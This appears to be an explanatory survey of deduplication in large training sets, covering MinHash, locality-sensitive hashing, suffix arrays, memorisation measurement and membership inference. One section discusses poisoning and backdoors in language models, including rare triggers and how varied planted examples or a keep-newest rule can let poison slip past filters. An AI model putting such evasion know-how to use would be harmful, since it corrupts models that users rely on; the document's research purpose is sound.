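# Near-duplicate removal in large training sets and its effects on memorisation and data poisoning

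## Repeated, memorised and planted training examples

Deduplication is the removal of exact or near-duplicates from a dataset before training a model on it. Developers apply it to text for language models and to pictures for image models. It is part of the curation pipeline, which also extracts and filters raw crawled data to produce a training set. Developers deduplicate partly to avoid wasted training, since a model gains very little from the thousandth copy of a page, and partly because models tend to reproduce passages that occur many times in their training data. Researchers have also begun to ask whether the same filters remove examples planted to change the trained model.

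A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly publishes new snapshots of the web. Nobody could read all of the text before training, so copies get in unnoticed, and material written by an adversary can too.

### Why web data repeats itself

Crawling creates copies because a crawler that returns to a site every few months stores the same page again each time, whether or not anyone has edited it. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) processed Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024 and found only 41.4 billion different texts among 184.9 billion documents. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) found similar repetition in a much narrower part of the web. It extracted 786 million texts from 26 crawls of German academic websites, of which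 111 million were distinct. That is an average of seven copies per text, but only 32% of the texts appeared in more than one crawl. A single crawl can also contain copies, when the crawler fetches a page twice or when two addresses serve the same text.

Websites copy one another too. Mirrors republish another site's pages in full, and newspapers run the same agency story with different opening lines. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found many such pairs of stories in datasets of news text. Boilerplate, such as licences, menus, headers and footers, recurs on pages that have nothing else in common. One piece of boilerplate, a sentence of wedding advice, occurs more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of cleaned web pages.

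Templates produce a less obvious kind of repetition. A program fills the same few sentences with different names, dates and prices and publishes a page for each combination. Lee and colleagues cite two nearly identical flight advertisements that differ in their cities, countries, months and number of flights a week. Li and colleagues found tax-rate pages for many jurisdictions, and some groups of templated pages in their data contained hundreds of thousands of documents. The pages in such a group may all differ slightly, so a search for identical documents can miss all of them.

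### What counts as a duplicate

An exact duplicate is a document, passage or image file identical to another in the training set. Whether two items count as identical depends on what the developer compares. Idahl and colleagues reduced 84.9 million captured PDF files to 15.0 million by discarding files that matched byte for byte. After extracting the text, they found another 2.4 million documents whose wording matched that of a different file. A developer can also compare passages instead of whole documents. Lee and colleagues treated any run of 50 or more tokens that occurred in two documents as a duplicate, even if the rest of the documents differed.

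A near-duplicate is an item whose measured similarity to another exceeds a threshold the developer has chosen. One measure is edit similarity, which is calculated by counting the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one document into the other, dividing that count by the length of the longer document, and subtracting the result from 1. Lee and colleagues set their threshold at 0.8. Two 100-token pages that differ by 15 edits have an edit similarity of 0.85, so they would count as near-duplicates. If they differed by 25 edits, their similarity would be 0.75, which is below the threshold.

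The 0.8 threshold is a choice made by developers. Others measure the overlap of short word sequences, or the closeness of embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent each item. Two pages can therefore count as near-duplicates in one pipeline but not in another. This matters most for fuzzy duplicates, which are copies of a passage with some tokens replaced, inserted or moved. Whether a filter catches such a copy depends on how much of it has changed and how the filter measures the change.

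Two documents with a high similarity score may not be interchangeable. Li and colleagues compared web pages by their embeddings and measured a false-positive rate of 37.5% even in the top band of similarity, from 0.99 to 1. Developers who process billions of documents often tolerate such mistakes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes accepting some false positives in return for a fast filter that misses few duplicates.

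Whether two examples count as duplicates also depends on what the model is meant to learn. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of scanned documents, counts two scans of one page as duplicates, but also two purchase orders on the same printed form, even though they record different orders. The benchmark tests whether models can recognise a document's type, which depends largely on layout, so a model trained on one of the forms has already seen most of what it needs to classify the other. It would make no sense to treat the two orders as duplicates if the model were meant to learn what people ordered.

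Once a developer has found a group of duplicates, they can either keep one member and delete the rest (keep-one) or delete the whole group (delete-all). Keep-one is the more natural choice when the aim is to save computation without losing content, but it requires a rule for choosing which member to keep. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, describes preferring documents from curated sources over Common Crawl pages, and recent documents over older ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents another open model, describes a pipeline that keeps the most recently crawled member of each group of near-duplicates. When the same pipeline removes repeated passages inside documents, it keeps at least one occurrence, whereas earlier methods of this type kept none.

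The keep-one rule reduces a thousand copies of a private letter to one, but the model still trains on that copy. The delete-all rule removes the letter entirely, but it would also remove a famous poem that a thousand sites reproduce.

### How researchers measure memorisation

Memorisation is a model's retention of particular training examples. It shows when the model reproduces an example or treats it measurably differently from text outside its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use "extraction" only for reproduction, and stress that a model can memorise a passage even if no prompt reliably makes it reproduce that passage. Finding no copying is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised nothing.

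The simplest test measures how much a model copies from its training data without being prompted to. Researchers have the model generate many texts from an empty prompt, then search the training data for matches. Lee and colleagues counted a generated token as memorised if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that also occurs word for word in the training set. If 2,000 of 100,000 generated tokens fall in such runs, the copying rate is 2%. Researchers don't have to guess what the model might have memorised, but the test detects only the passages that the model happens to generate.

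Prefix completion is a more thorough test. The researcher prompts the model with the opening of a passage from the training set (the prefix) and checks whether the model continues with the words that follow in the original (the suffix). Fifty tokens for each part is a common choice, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Lee and colleagues prompted with 32 tokens and accepted continuations close to the original. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, describe work in which counting near matches as well as exact ones doubled the measured memorisation.

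A memorisation test has to allow for continuations that are easy to guess. Cooper and colleagues compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with similar passages from after its training cutoff. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorised. Predictability therefore explained about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the rate for the later passages fell almost to zero.

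Cooper and colleagues also count a passage as part of the training set if the set contains a near-duplicate of it, because the model has in effect trained on the content. Deleting every exact copy of a passage therefore doesn't make it new to the model if an altered copy remains.

Membership inference is a test of whether a given example was in a model's training set, based on the model's behaviour. It doesn't require the model to reproduce anything. Typically, the tester computes a score from the probability that the model assigns to the example and treats an unusually high score as a sign of membership.

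One measure is ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of members that the test correctly flags against the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, as the tester moves the cut-off. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose two members score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.2. The member scores higher in three of the four possible member/non-member pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

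The other figure is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The tester chooses what share of non-members the test may wrongly flag, then measures what share of members it correctly flags. With 1,000 members, 1,000 non-members and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test may flag 10 non-members. If it flags 60 members at the same cut-off, the true-positive rate is 6%, compared with 1% for guessing.

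An average over all cut-offs can hide a useless test, so *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues for reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. One standard attack in that paper identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks on a set of small images both had an AUC of about 0.81, but one found far more members than the other at very low false-positive rates. Performance at these low rates is what matters when someone wants to know whether a particular person's record was in the data.

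### Planted text and planted behaviour

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data to change what the trained model does. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines it as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. The adversary needs no access to the model or the code that trains it.

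Such control can be cheap with web data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought enough lapsed web domains to replace 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned image links. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) has since reported deliberately made junk in FineWeb, a public training set derived from Common Crawl. A search of more than 443 million documents found one page from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. This shows that such junk can get into training data, but it is not evidence of harm to any model.

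A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), the trigger may be a word, a sentence, a style of writing or a faint pattern in an image. Adversaries prefer triggers that are rare in ordinary use, because the model then behaves normally and users have no reason to suspect it. Some experiments, including those in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), use a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German.

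Many poisoning attacks use no trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers adversaries who want a model to pass on certain claims or recommendations to its users, and others who want to make the model worse.

The adversary's goal matters more for deduplication than the trigger does. An adversary who wants the model to reproduce a text word for word, such as an invented quotation, benefits from repeating it, and the repeated copies are necessarily alike. If the goal is instead to teach the model a behaviour, such as replying in German after the trigger, the planted examples need to share only the association between trigger and response, and can vary in subject, wording and length.

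*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss language model, describes how the model's developers planted two types of harmless material in its training data for research. To study memorisation, they wrote documents about 100 fictional events and repeated different portions of them 10, 100 or 1,000 times. To study poisoning, they wrote 50 different conversations in which a trigger follows an English question and the assistant replies in German, and included each one twice.

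Running a keep-one exact-duplicate filter over that corpus would reduce a document with 1,000 copies to a single copy, but it would reduce the planted conversations only from 100 to 50, and all 50 would still teach the same rule. A delete-all filter would remove the planted conversations completely, but only because each happened to occur twice. If the developers had written 100 different conversations, neither filter would have removed any of them. A near-duplicate filter might catch some if they shared enough wording to exceed its threshold.

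Deduplication compares examples for similarity. It does not check whether a claim is true or whether a conversation carries a hidden rule, so it can affect poison only where planted examples resemble one another or something already in the data. Even then, it may keep the poisoned copy. A rule like the one in *Olmo 3*, which keeps the most recently crawled near-duplicate, would keep a newly altered copy of an old page and remove the original. Whether a filter removes planted examples therefore depends on how it measures similarity, what threshold it uses and which copy it keeps.

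## How near-duplicate text is found and removed

Comparing every document with every other one would find near-duplicates, but it takes too long. A set of 3 million web pages contains about 4.5 trillion pairs. In *FOLD*, Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) needed five days to compare them all on a 32-core machine. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, so 3 billion pages would take a million times as long.

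Developers usually remove exact duplicates first, because finding them takes little computation. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, and always gives the same number for the same text, so a program can find exact duplicates by looking for repeated numbers. Reflection, the company that developed the language model Beam, started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion documents left after hashing the text of each page and deleting the repeats, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

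Most pipelines follow the same steps to remove near-duplicates. They normalise the text, cut it into shingles, compute a short signature for each document, and group documents whose signatures partly match. Some pipelines then check each candidate pair more carefully. The last step is to join matching pairs into clusters and delete all or part of each cluster.

### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

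Normalising removes differences that the developer considers unimportant. The pipeline in *UltraData-Code* (2026), a collection of source code, converts everything to lower case, strips accents and evens out spacing. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also replace numbers in ordinary prose with a placeholder, so templated sentences that differ only in a date or price become identical. They leave numbers in code alone, because changing a constant can change what a program does.

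A shingle is a short run of consecutive words or tokens. The pipeline treats a document as the set of its shingles, counting each distinct shingle once and ignoring its position. Splitting text into words is harder in languages such as Thai and Chinese, which don't put spaces between words. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) processed more than 1,000 languages, and used a related language's word splitter for any language that had none of its own.

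Developers use shingles of different lengths. FineWeb uses five words and *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) uses 13, while *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing data for later stages of training, defaults to three characters. Very short shingles occur by chance in unrelated texts, which raises the similarity of every pair. Long shingles rarely match by chance, but changing one word alters every shingle that contains it, which can be 13 shingles when each is 13 words long, compared with five when each is five words long.

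Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles two documents share, divided by the number that occur in either. The sentences "The ferry leaves the island at nine" and "The ferry leaves the island at noon" each contain five three-word shingles. They share four of these and have six distinct shingles between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 4/6, or about 0.67.

### Why MinHash works

MinHash replaces a document's shingles with a short signature from which a program can estimate Jaccard similarity. To compute one value of the signature, the program hashes every shingle and keeps the lowest result. It repeats this with a different hash function for each further value. The table below gives made-up hash values for the two ferry sentences.

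| Shingle | Occurs in | Hash function 1 | Hash function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ferry leaves | both | 52 | 63 |
| ferry leaves the | both | 17 | 41 |
| leaves the island | both | 88 | 12 |
| the island at | both | 34 | 95 |
| island at nine | first only | 71 | 28 |
| island at noon | second only | 9 | 77 |

Under hash function 1, the lowest value is 17 for the first sentence and 9 for the second, so their MinHash values differ. Under hash function 2, the lowest value is 12 for both sentences, so their MinHash values match.

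Whether the values agree depends on which of the six shingles has the lowest hash. If it is one of the four shared shingles, it is the minimum for both sentences, and the values agree. If it is "island at noon" or "island at nine", the values differ, because only one of the sentences contains that shingle. A good hash function makes each of the six equally likely to have the lowest hash, so the chance of agreement is 4/6, which is the Jaccard similarity. The argument works for any two sets of shingles.

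The share of values that agree therefore estimates the similarity, and more hash functions make the estimate more accurate. With 112 hash functions, the ferry sentences would agree on about 75 values, usually between 65 and 85. The signature is the same size for a tweet as for a novel. Early pipelines used much shorter signatures. OpenAI used just 10 hashes for the GPT-3 training data, according to the company's description, quoted in a post by nelhage on the blog *Made of Bugs*.

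### Bands and the chance of a match

Short signatures make each comparison faster, but there are still too many pairs to compare. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) solves this by putting similar documents in the same bucket, so the program compares only documents that share a bucket. LSH cuts each signature into bands of several values. Two documents go into the same bucket if they agree on every value in at least one band.

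In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used 112 hash functions, split into 14 bands of 8. Suppose two pages have a similarity of 0.8. The chance that they agree on any one hash value is 0.8, so the chance that they agree on all eight values in a band is 0.8⁸, or about 0.168. The chance that they match in none of the 14 bands is (1 − 0.168)¹⁴, or about 0.076, so they have a 92% chance of matching in at least one.

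A pair with similarity s matches on all r hashes in at least one of b bands with probability 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The table gives the results for three settings.

| Similarity | 8 bands of 8 | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 57% | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

No setting gives a sharp cut-off. Penedo and colleagues designed FineWeb's filter to match documents that are at least 75% similar, but it misses almost a quarter of pairs at exactly that level and matches more than half of pairs that are 70% similar. With the 450-band setting, which Lee and colleagues used, the probability of a match rises much more steeply with similarity. That setting needs 9,000 hashes per document, about 80 times as many as FineWeb's, and Penedo and colleagues judged that using fewer hashes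 justified the extra uncertainty near the threshold.

The formula also gives the expected share of duplicates that a pipeline will miss. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, used 8 bands of 8 hashes and a threshold of 0.8. The paper notes that the filter has only a 77% chance of proposing a pair at the threshold, so the amount removed is a lower bound. Bore and colleagues measured misses directly by running a standard LSH pipeline on the 3 million pages they had already compared pair by pair. The pipeline took two hours instead of five days and found 92% of the near-duplicates.

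### False matches and chains

FineWeb's pipeline treats any two documents that share a band as duplicates, without checking further. Two documents with a similarity of 0.5 have only a 5% chance of matching, but a page with 100 neighbours at that similarity would match five of them on average. A page built from a popular template can easily have that many.

One remedy is to require a match in more than one band. *UltraData-Code* describes a filter with 17 bands of 15 hashes, which links two files only if they share at least one, two or three bands, depending on the file type. By the same reasoning as above, files with a similarity of 0.8 have a 46% chance of sharing at least one band, but only a 12% chance of sharing at least two. At 0.9, the chances are 98% and 89%. Requiring more shared bands therefore removes weak matches but also misses many fairly strong ones.

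Other pipelines use the buckets only to find candidate pairs. Beam's developers, like Lee and colleagues, then counted the edits that separate each pair. The edit count reflects word order, which a set of shingles largely ignores. If someone shuffles the paragraphs of an article, nearly all of its shingles survive, but turning it back into the original takes many edits. Counting edits takes a lot of computation, so for some very long documents and very repetitive clusters, Beam's developers deleted the lower-ranked documents without the full check.

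Neither check prevents the errors that arise when a pipeline joins pairs into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, FineWeb's pipeline puts all three in one cluster even if A and C don't match. Suppose a crawler repeatedly captures a news page that shows the nine latest items, and one new item replaces the oldest between captures. Consecutive captures share eight of their ten distinct items, a similarity of about 0.8. The tenth capture shares no items with the first, but a chain of matches puts them in the same cluster. Keeping only one capture would delete half of the 18 news items.

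Lee and colleagues found that most of the near-duplicate clusters in C4 were pairs, but 280 contained more than 5,000 documents each, and one contained 250,933. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a system that the company Zyphra has used on more than 30 billion documents. In each bucket, the system keeps the document with the lowest identifier and deletes the others. It does not build clusters, because common boilerplate would create enormous ones.

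This reduces chaining but does not eliminate it. If page 2 matches page 1 in one band, and page 3 matches page 2 in another, the system deletes both page 2 and page 3, though page 3 may not match page 1, the only page left. Similarly, when a new page matches an older release of data, the system deletes the page but keeps its signature in the index, so the system can later delete pages that resemble only that deleted page. Bore and colleagues avoid this by comparing each new document with the documents they have already accepted.

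### What to delete

Developers also differ in which members of a cluster they keep. FineWeb's pipeline picks one at random, while the *Wieszcz-XIX* pipeline keeps the longest. Beam's developers ranked documents by source and quality. *UltraData-Code* describes a more lenient rule, which keeps half the files in each cluster and favours those from repositories that more users have starred.

Wang and colleagues argue that the number of copies to keep should depend on how often a passage occurs and how long it is. Passages that occur only a few times are often quotations or ordinary paragraphs, while those that occur very often tend to be menus, licences and advertisements. Their rule initially keeps seven copies of a 64-character passage that has 10. It keeps one copy of any passage that has thousands of copies or is at least 512 characters long. Compared with keeping a single copy of every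 repeated passage, the rule raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 52.14 to 52.90. This gain is small, and the two datasets also differed in size, since keeping single copies left about 12% less text.

### Passages repeated in different documents

Whole-document comparison misses duplicated text that makes up only part of a page. If two pages have 1,000 shingles each and share a passage of 200, their similarity is 200/1,800, or 0.11. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would also delete many pages that share only a menu. Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents from a large corpus, then split the remaining text into lines. Lines that occurred once made up only 54% of the text, and those that occurred more than 20 times made up 11%.

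An alternative is to measure containment, the share of one document's text that occurs in another. *Wieszcz-XIX* ran this test after deduplication and found that 180 of the 2,944 documents sampled to be held out from training had at least half of their text in the training data. Beam's developers used containment to keep test questions out of their training set, deleting any document, regardless of length, that contained at least 30% of the 13-token sequences in a test item.

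Lee and colleagues used a suffix array to find repeated passages anywhere in a dataset. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text. Their program joins all the documents and sorts every suffix alphabetically, which puts suffixes that start with the same words next to each other. It then goes down the list and looks for neighbours that share at least their first 50 tokens. This takes time roughly proportional to the size of the dataset.

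A suffix array finds only exact matches, so it misses a copy in which no run of 50 tokens survives unchanged. It also misses documents shorter than 50 tokens, even identical ones. These make up 90% of the documents in LM1B, a benchmark of single sentences from the news. Cutting out passages can also damage the remaining text. Lee and colleagues warn that if an attribution recurs across many pages, the filter may remove it and leave the text it belonged to.

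The two methods overlap considerably. In C4, 77% of the documents that Lee and colleagues deleted as near-duplicates also contained a repeated string of 50 tokens. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports small experiments in which MinHash alone gave worse models than removing repeated strings, and using both was no better than removing repeated strings alone. The developers still ran MinHash first, because it is easier to scale and leaves less text for the string search, which takes more computation.

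A suffix array takes up about 8 bytes per token, or 8 terabytes for a trillion tokens, so developers split large datasets into parts (shards) and process each one separately. The filter then cannot detect copies in different shards. Wang and colleagues calculated the effect for a filter that deletes every copy of any passage occurring more than once in a shard. If a passage has C copies spread at random over N shards, the expected share that survives is (1 − 1/N)ᶜ⁻¹. With 100 shards, on average 99% of the copies survive if a passage has two, and about 37% survive if it has 100. A passage with 1,000 copies will probably disappear completely. Developers may therefore unintentionally delete common passages entirely while leaving most rare repeats untouched.

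Bloom filters can find exact repeats using little memory. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each paragraph, the program computes several hashes, each of which gives a position in the row. If the bits at those positions are all 1 already, the program treats the paragraph as a repeat. Otherwise, it sets them to 1. An exact repeat always gives the same positions, so the program never misses one. But several earlier paragraphs may together have set all the bits for a new paragraph, which the program then deletes by mistake. These mistakes become more common as the row fills up. Yang and colleagues tested a related system that stores LSH bands in Bloom filters, and its false matches increased once the dataset outgrew the planned capacity.

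Dolma, an open training set, was deduplicated using Bloom filters on web addresses, documents and paragraphs, according to Penedo and colleagues. With this method, a paragraph with one changed character counts as new unless normalisation removes the difference. RealNews, a collection of news articles, was deduplicated by comparing only the first 100 characters of each article. Lee and colleagues later found that 13.63% of its articles were near-duplicates, many of them the same story with a different opening or formatting.

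### Semantic deduplication

Two texts can have the same meaning but share almost no shingles, so semantic deduplication compares their embeddings instead. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes SemDeDup, which removes documents whose embeddings lie very close together. SemDeDup first groups the embeddings into clusters to reduce searching.

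Comparing embeddings can catch paraphrases that neither MinHash nor a suffix array would find. But an embedding summarises a whole text, so a copied paragraph in a long document may barely affect it, and two different texts about the same subject may look like duplicates. Li and colleagues found many false matches even among the most similar web pages, which suggests that embeddings alone are a poor basis for deleting documents. *CuratorKIT* offers exact, MinHash and embedding filters as separate options, which seems sensible because each makes different mistakes.

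### Searching a collection that keeps growing

Developers keep adding new crawls to their datasets, and checking each one against everything they already have gets slower as the buckets fill up. On LM1B, Bore and colleagues found that a standard LSH pipeline slowed from 7,823 to 139 documents a second as the collection grew to 30 million. Their system, FOLD, replaces the buckets with a graph that links each document to its nearest neighbours. To check a new document, FOLD starts at one point in the graph and repeatedly moves to documents more similar to the new one. It stops after a fixed amount of searching, so each check takes about the same time however large the collection is.

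Ordinary MinHash similarity worked badly for the graph search. Most documents in a collection have very little in common, so many neighbours get the same low score and the search has no basis for choosing between them. With that measure, it found only 10% of the duplicates in LM1B that the LSH pipeline had found. Bore and colleagues solved the problem by converting each signature of 112 values into a row of 4,096 bits. Each value sets the bit at the position given by its remainder after division by 4,096. Different values sometimes set the same bit, which breaks many of the ties. These collisions are too rare to create false duplicates, because two unrelated documents share only about three bits, whereas a similarity of 0.7 requires about 91.

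In tests on four datasets at 30 million documents, FOLD found 94% to 97% of the duplicates that the LSH pipeline found. That pipeline had missed 8% of the true near-duplicates in the smaller test, so FOLD probably catches a smaller share of all true near-duplicates than these figures suggest. FOLD's speed stayed fairly steady up to 50 million documents, the largest collection tested.

This approach may not be able to handle a full training set, because the graph has to stay in memory. Yang and colleagues had no access to FOLD's code, so they built a graph with similar settings, which exceeded their limit of 900 gibibytes after about 449 million documents. Beam's developers still had 97 billion documents after removing exact duplicates. PUFFER instead keeps sorted lists of LSH bands on disk, using about 128 bytes per document. It indexed a billion documents in 1.75 hours, not including the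 time to compute the signatures.

### How much text the filters remove

The share of duplicates varies enormously between datasets, and depends partly on who measures it.

| Dataset | Near-duplicate documents, Lee and colleagues | Tokens in repeated 50-token strings, Lee and colleagues | Near-duplicate documents, Bore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% | 2.02% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% | 7.20% |
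| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% | 1.98% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% | – |
| Common Crawl (one snapshot) | – | – | 40.66% |

C4 and RealNews contain far fewer duplicates than raw Common Crawl pages, partly because their creators had already removed some. The two teams' figures for RealNews differ by almost a factor of two, although both processed more than 30 million articles. They used different similarity tests and may also have counted differently, since a count can include both documents in a duplicate pair or only the one that the filter deletes. For C4, Bore and colleagues sampled 30 million of its roughly 360 million documents. Sampling misses duplicates because a document and its copy may not both be in the sample.

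Near-duplicate filters remove far more from recent web datasets. After removing exact duplicates, Beam's developers ran their near-duplicate filter on 111.0 trillion tokens of text, excluding non-English pages, and 52.7 trillion remained. The filter removed 53% of general English text, 52% of code pages and 36% of mathematics. By contrast, the *Wieszcz-XIX* filter removed only 418 of 298,102 documents, which made up 0.225% of the text. Most of these were repeated scans of the same book, or newspaper issues that libraries had catalogued more than once.

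### Within each crawl or across all of them

Developers can search for duplicates within each web crawl snapshot separately or globally, across all snapshots. Penedo and colleagues tried the global approach when they built FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, deleting any page that matched one they had already kept. This cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, and the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. Models trained on 350 billion tokens of the result were barely better than models trained on the data with no deduplication, although the team had expected the global approach to give better models.

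To find out why, they trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot. One used the 31 billion tokens that the global filter had kept, and the other used 171 billion tokens of the text it had deleted, after removing duplicates within that text. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. A likely explanation is that good pages tend to stay online for years, so the filter kept their newest copies and deleted the older ones, while junk that appeared only once survived.

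Global deduplication had increased the proportion of junk, because the good pages were still in the dataset but each now counted only once. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens and got much better models. They also tried adding lighter global filters, such as keeping one page per web address, but all made the models worse. They suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from breaking up clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages, and that deleting copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

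These experiments measure benchmark scores after fairly short training runs, which include few of the repeated documents. Penedo and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 identical snapshots totalling 20 trillion tokens. Almost every document in a random sample of 1 billion tokens occurs only once, but in a sample of 1 trillion tokens most documents occur several times. Training on all of FineWeb would therefore involve much more repetition than the test runs did, and the best way to deduplicate the data might be different.

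Later results are consistent with the problem being the mixture of pages, not global deduplication itself. Wang and colleagues applied a global filter to FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb that a classifier had rated as educational and that therefore contained much less junk. The filter cut the dataset from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion, and the average benchmark score fell slightly, from 51.89 to 51.51. Removing repeated strings as well raised the score to 52.79.

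For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues went back to global deduplication, within each language, but recorded how many copies of each page there had been. They then used these counts and signs of quality to decide which pages to repeat in training, which improved the models further. Beam's developers also deduplicated across their whole dataset, then repeated the best English web pages up to about twice.

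The choice affects memorisation as well as benchmark scores. If a page appears unchanged in all 96 snapshots and the developer deduplicates each snapshot separately, the training set can still contain 96 copies of it.

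## What deduplication does to memorisation in language models

A model that trains on 96 copies of a page is more likely to reproduce it than a model that trains on one copy. To measure the difference, researchers either train the same kind of model on a dataset before and after deduplication, or compare how often a single model reproduces texts that occur different numbers of times in its training data. The before-and-after comparison tests a deduplication method more directly, but it requires training several models from scratch.

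### Training on C4 with and without duplicates

In 2021, Lee and colleagues compared three language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns). They trained one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated strings of 50 or more tokens. Each model made about two full passes (epochs) through its dataset.

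They then generated 100,000 texts from each model with an empty prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that fell in runs of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| C4 without near-duplicate documents | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| C4 without repeated 50-token strings | 0.138% | 0.168% |

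After one epoch, each filter had reduced copying at least tenfold. After two, the reduction was about sixfold for the near-duplicate filter and ninefold for the string filter. Copying had increased in both models trained on deduplicated data, perhaps because a second epoch repeats every remaining document, restoring some of the repetition that the filter removed. Lee and colleagues trained only one large model on each dataset, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

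Lee and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of documents from C4. When the document had duplicates in the training set, the model trained on the original C4 produced a close match to the real continuation more than 40% of the time. The two models trained on deduplicated C4 copied less, but they still copied more from documents that originally had duplicates than from unique ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that only stricter filtering would remove this difference. The difference may also arise because duplicated text is often formulaic and so easier to guess.

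Duplicates also distort the scores that developers use to compare models. Developers normally hold back part of a dataset, called the validation set, to test how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In C4, 4.6% of validation documents had a near-duplicate in the training set, compared with 14.4% in RealNews. The 61-word sentence of wedding advice in C4 occurs 61,036 times in the training set and 61 times in the validation set. A model can predict those 61 occurrences well by memorising the sentence.

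Lee and colleagues measured the effect on Transformer-XL, an earlier model trained on LM1B. They used perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Transformer-XL had a perplexity of 23.58 on validation sentences with no near-duplicate in the training set and 10.11 on those with one. Its perplexity on the whole validation set was 21.77, which made it look better at predicting new text than it was.

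Deduplication did not make the C4 models worse at predicting new text. On Wikipedia articles, removing repeated strings lowered perplexity by almost 3 points, while repeated training runs of a smaller model differed by about 1 point. The filtered models did worse on validation documents that had duplicates in the original training set, as expected if the unfiltered model had memorised some of them.

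These experiments count all copying equally, whether the model reproduces a phone number, a stock phrase or a famous quotation. Much of the copied text that Lee and colleagues looked at was fairly harmless, so a tenfold fall in copying may not reduce harm tenfold. They also warn that deduplication does not make it safe to train on bank passwords or medical records.

### How copying grows with the number of copies

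Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in a model's training data and in a large amount of text the model generated without a prompt. Sequences with 10 copies in the training data appeared in the generated text about 1,000 times as often as sequences with one.

A tenfold increase in the number of copies raised copying by a factor of 1,000, so copying rose roughly with the cube of the number of copies over this range. At that rate, removing five of ten copies would reduce copying about eightfold, so a filter that misses some duplicates can still be very useful.

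The number of times a model reproduced a training sequence rose faster than the number of times that sequence appeared in the training data. This held for every model tested, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and across different sequence lengths and sampling methods. Doubling the number of training epochs roughly tripled the expected number of copies in the output, however often the sequence occurred in the training data.

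Kandpal and colleagues also generated a million texts with each of two models from Lee and colleagues. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, and the model trained without repeated strings produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. This supports the earlier result with a different measure, but does not test the filter independently, because the models were the same.

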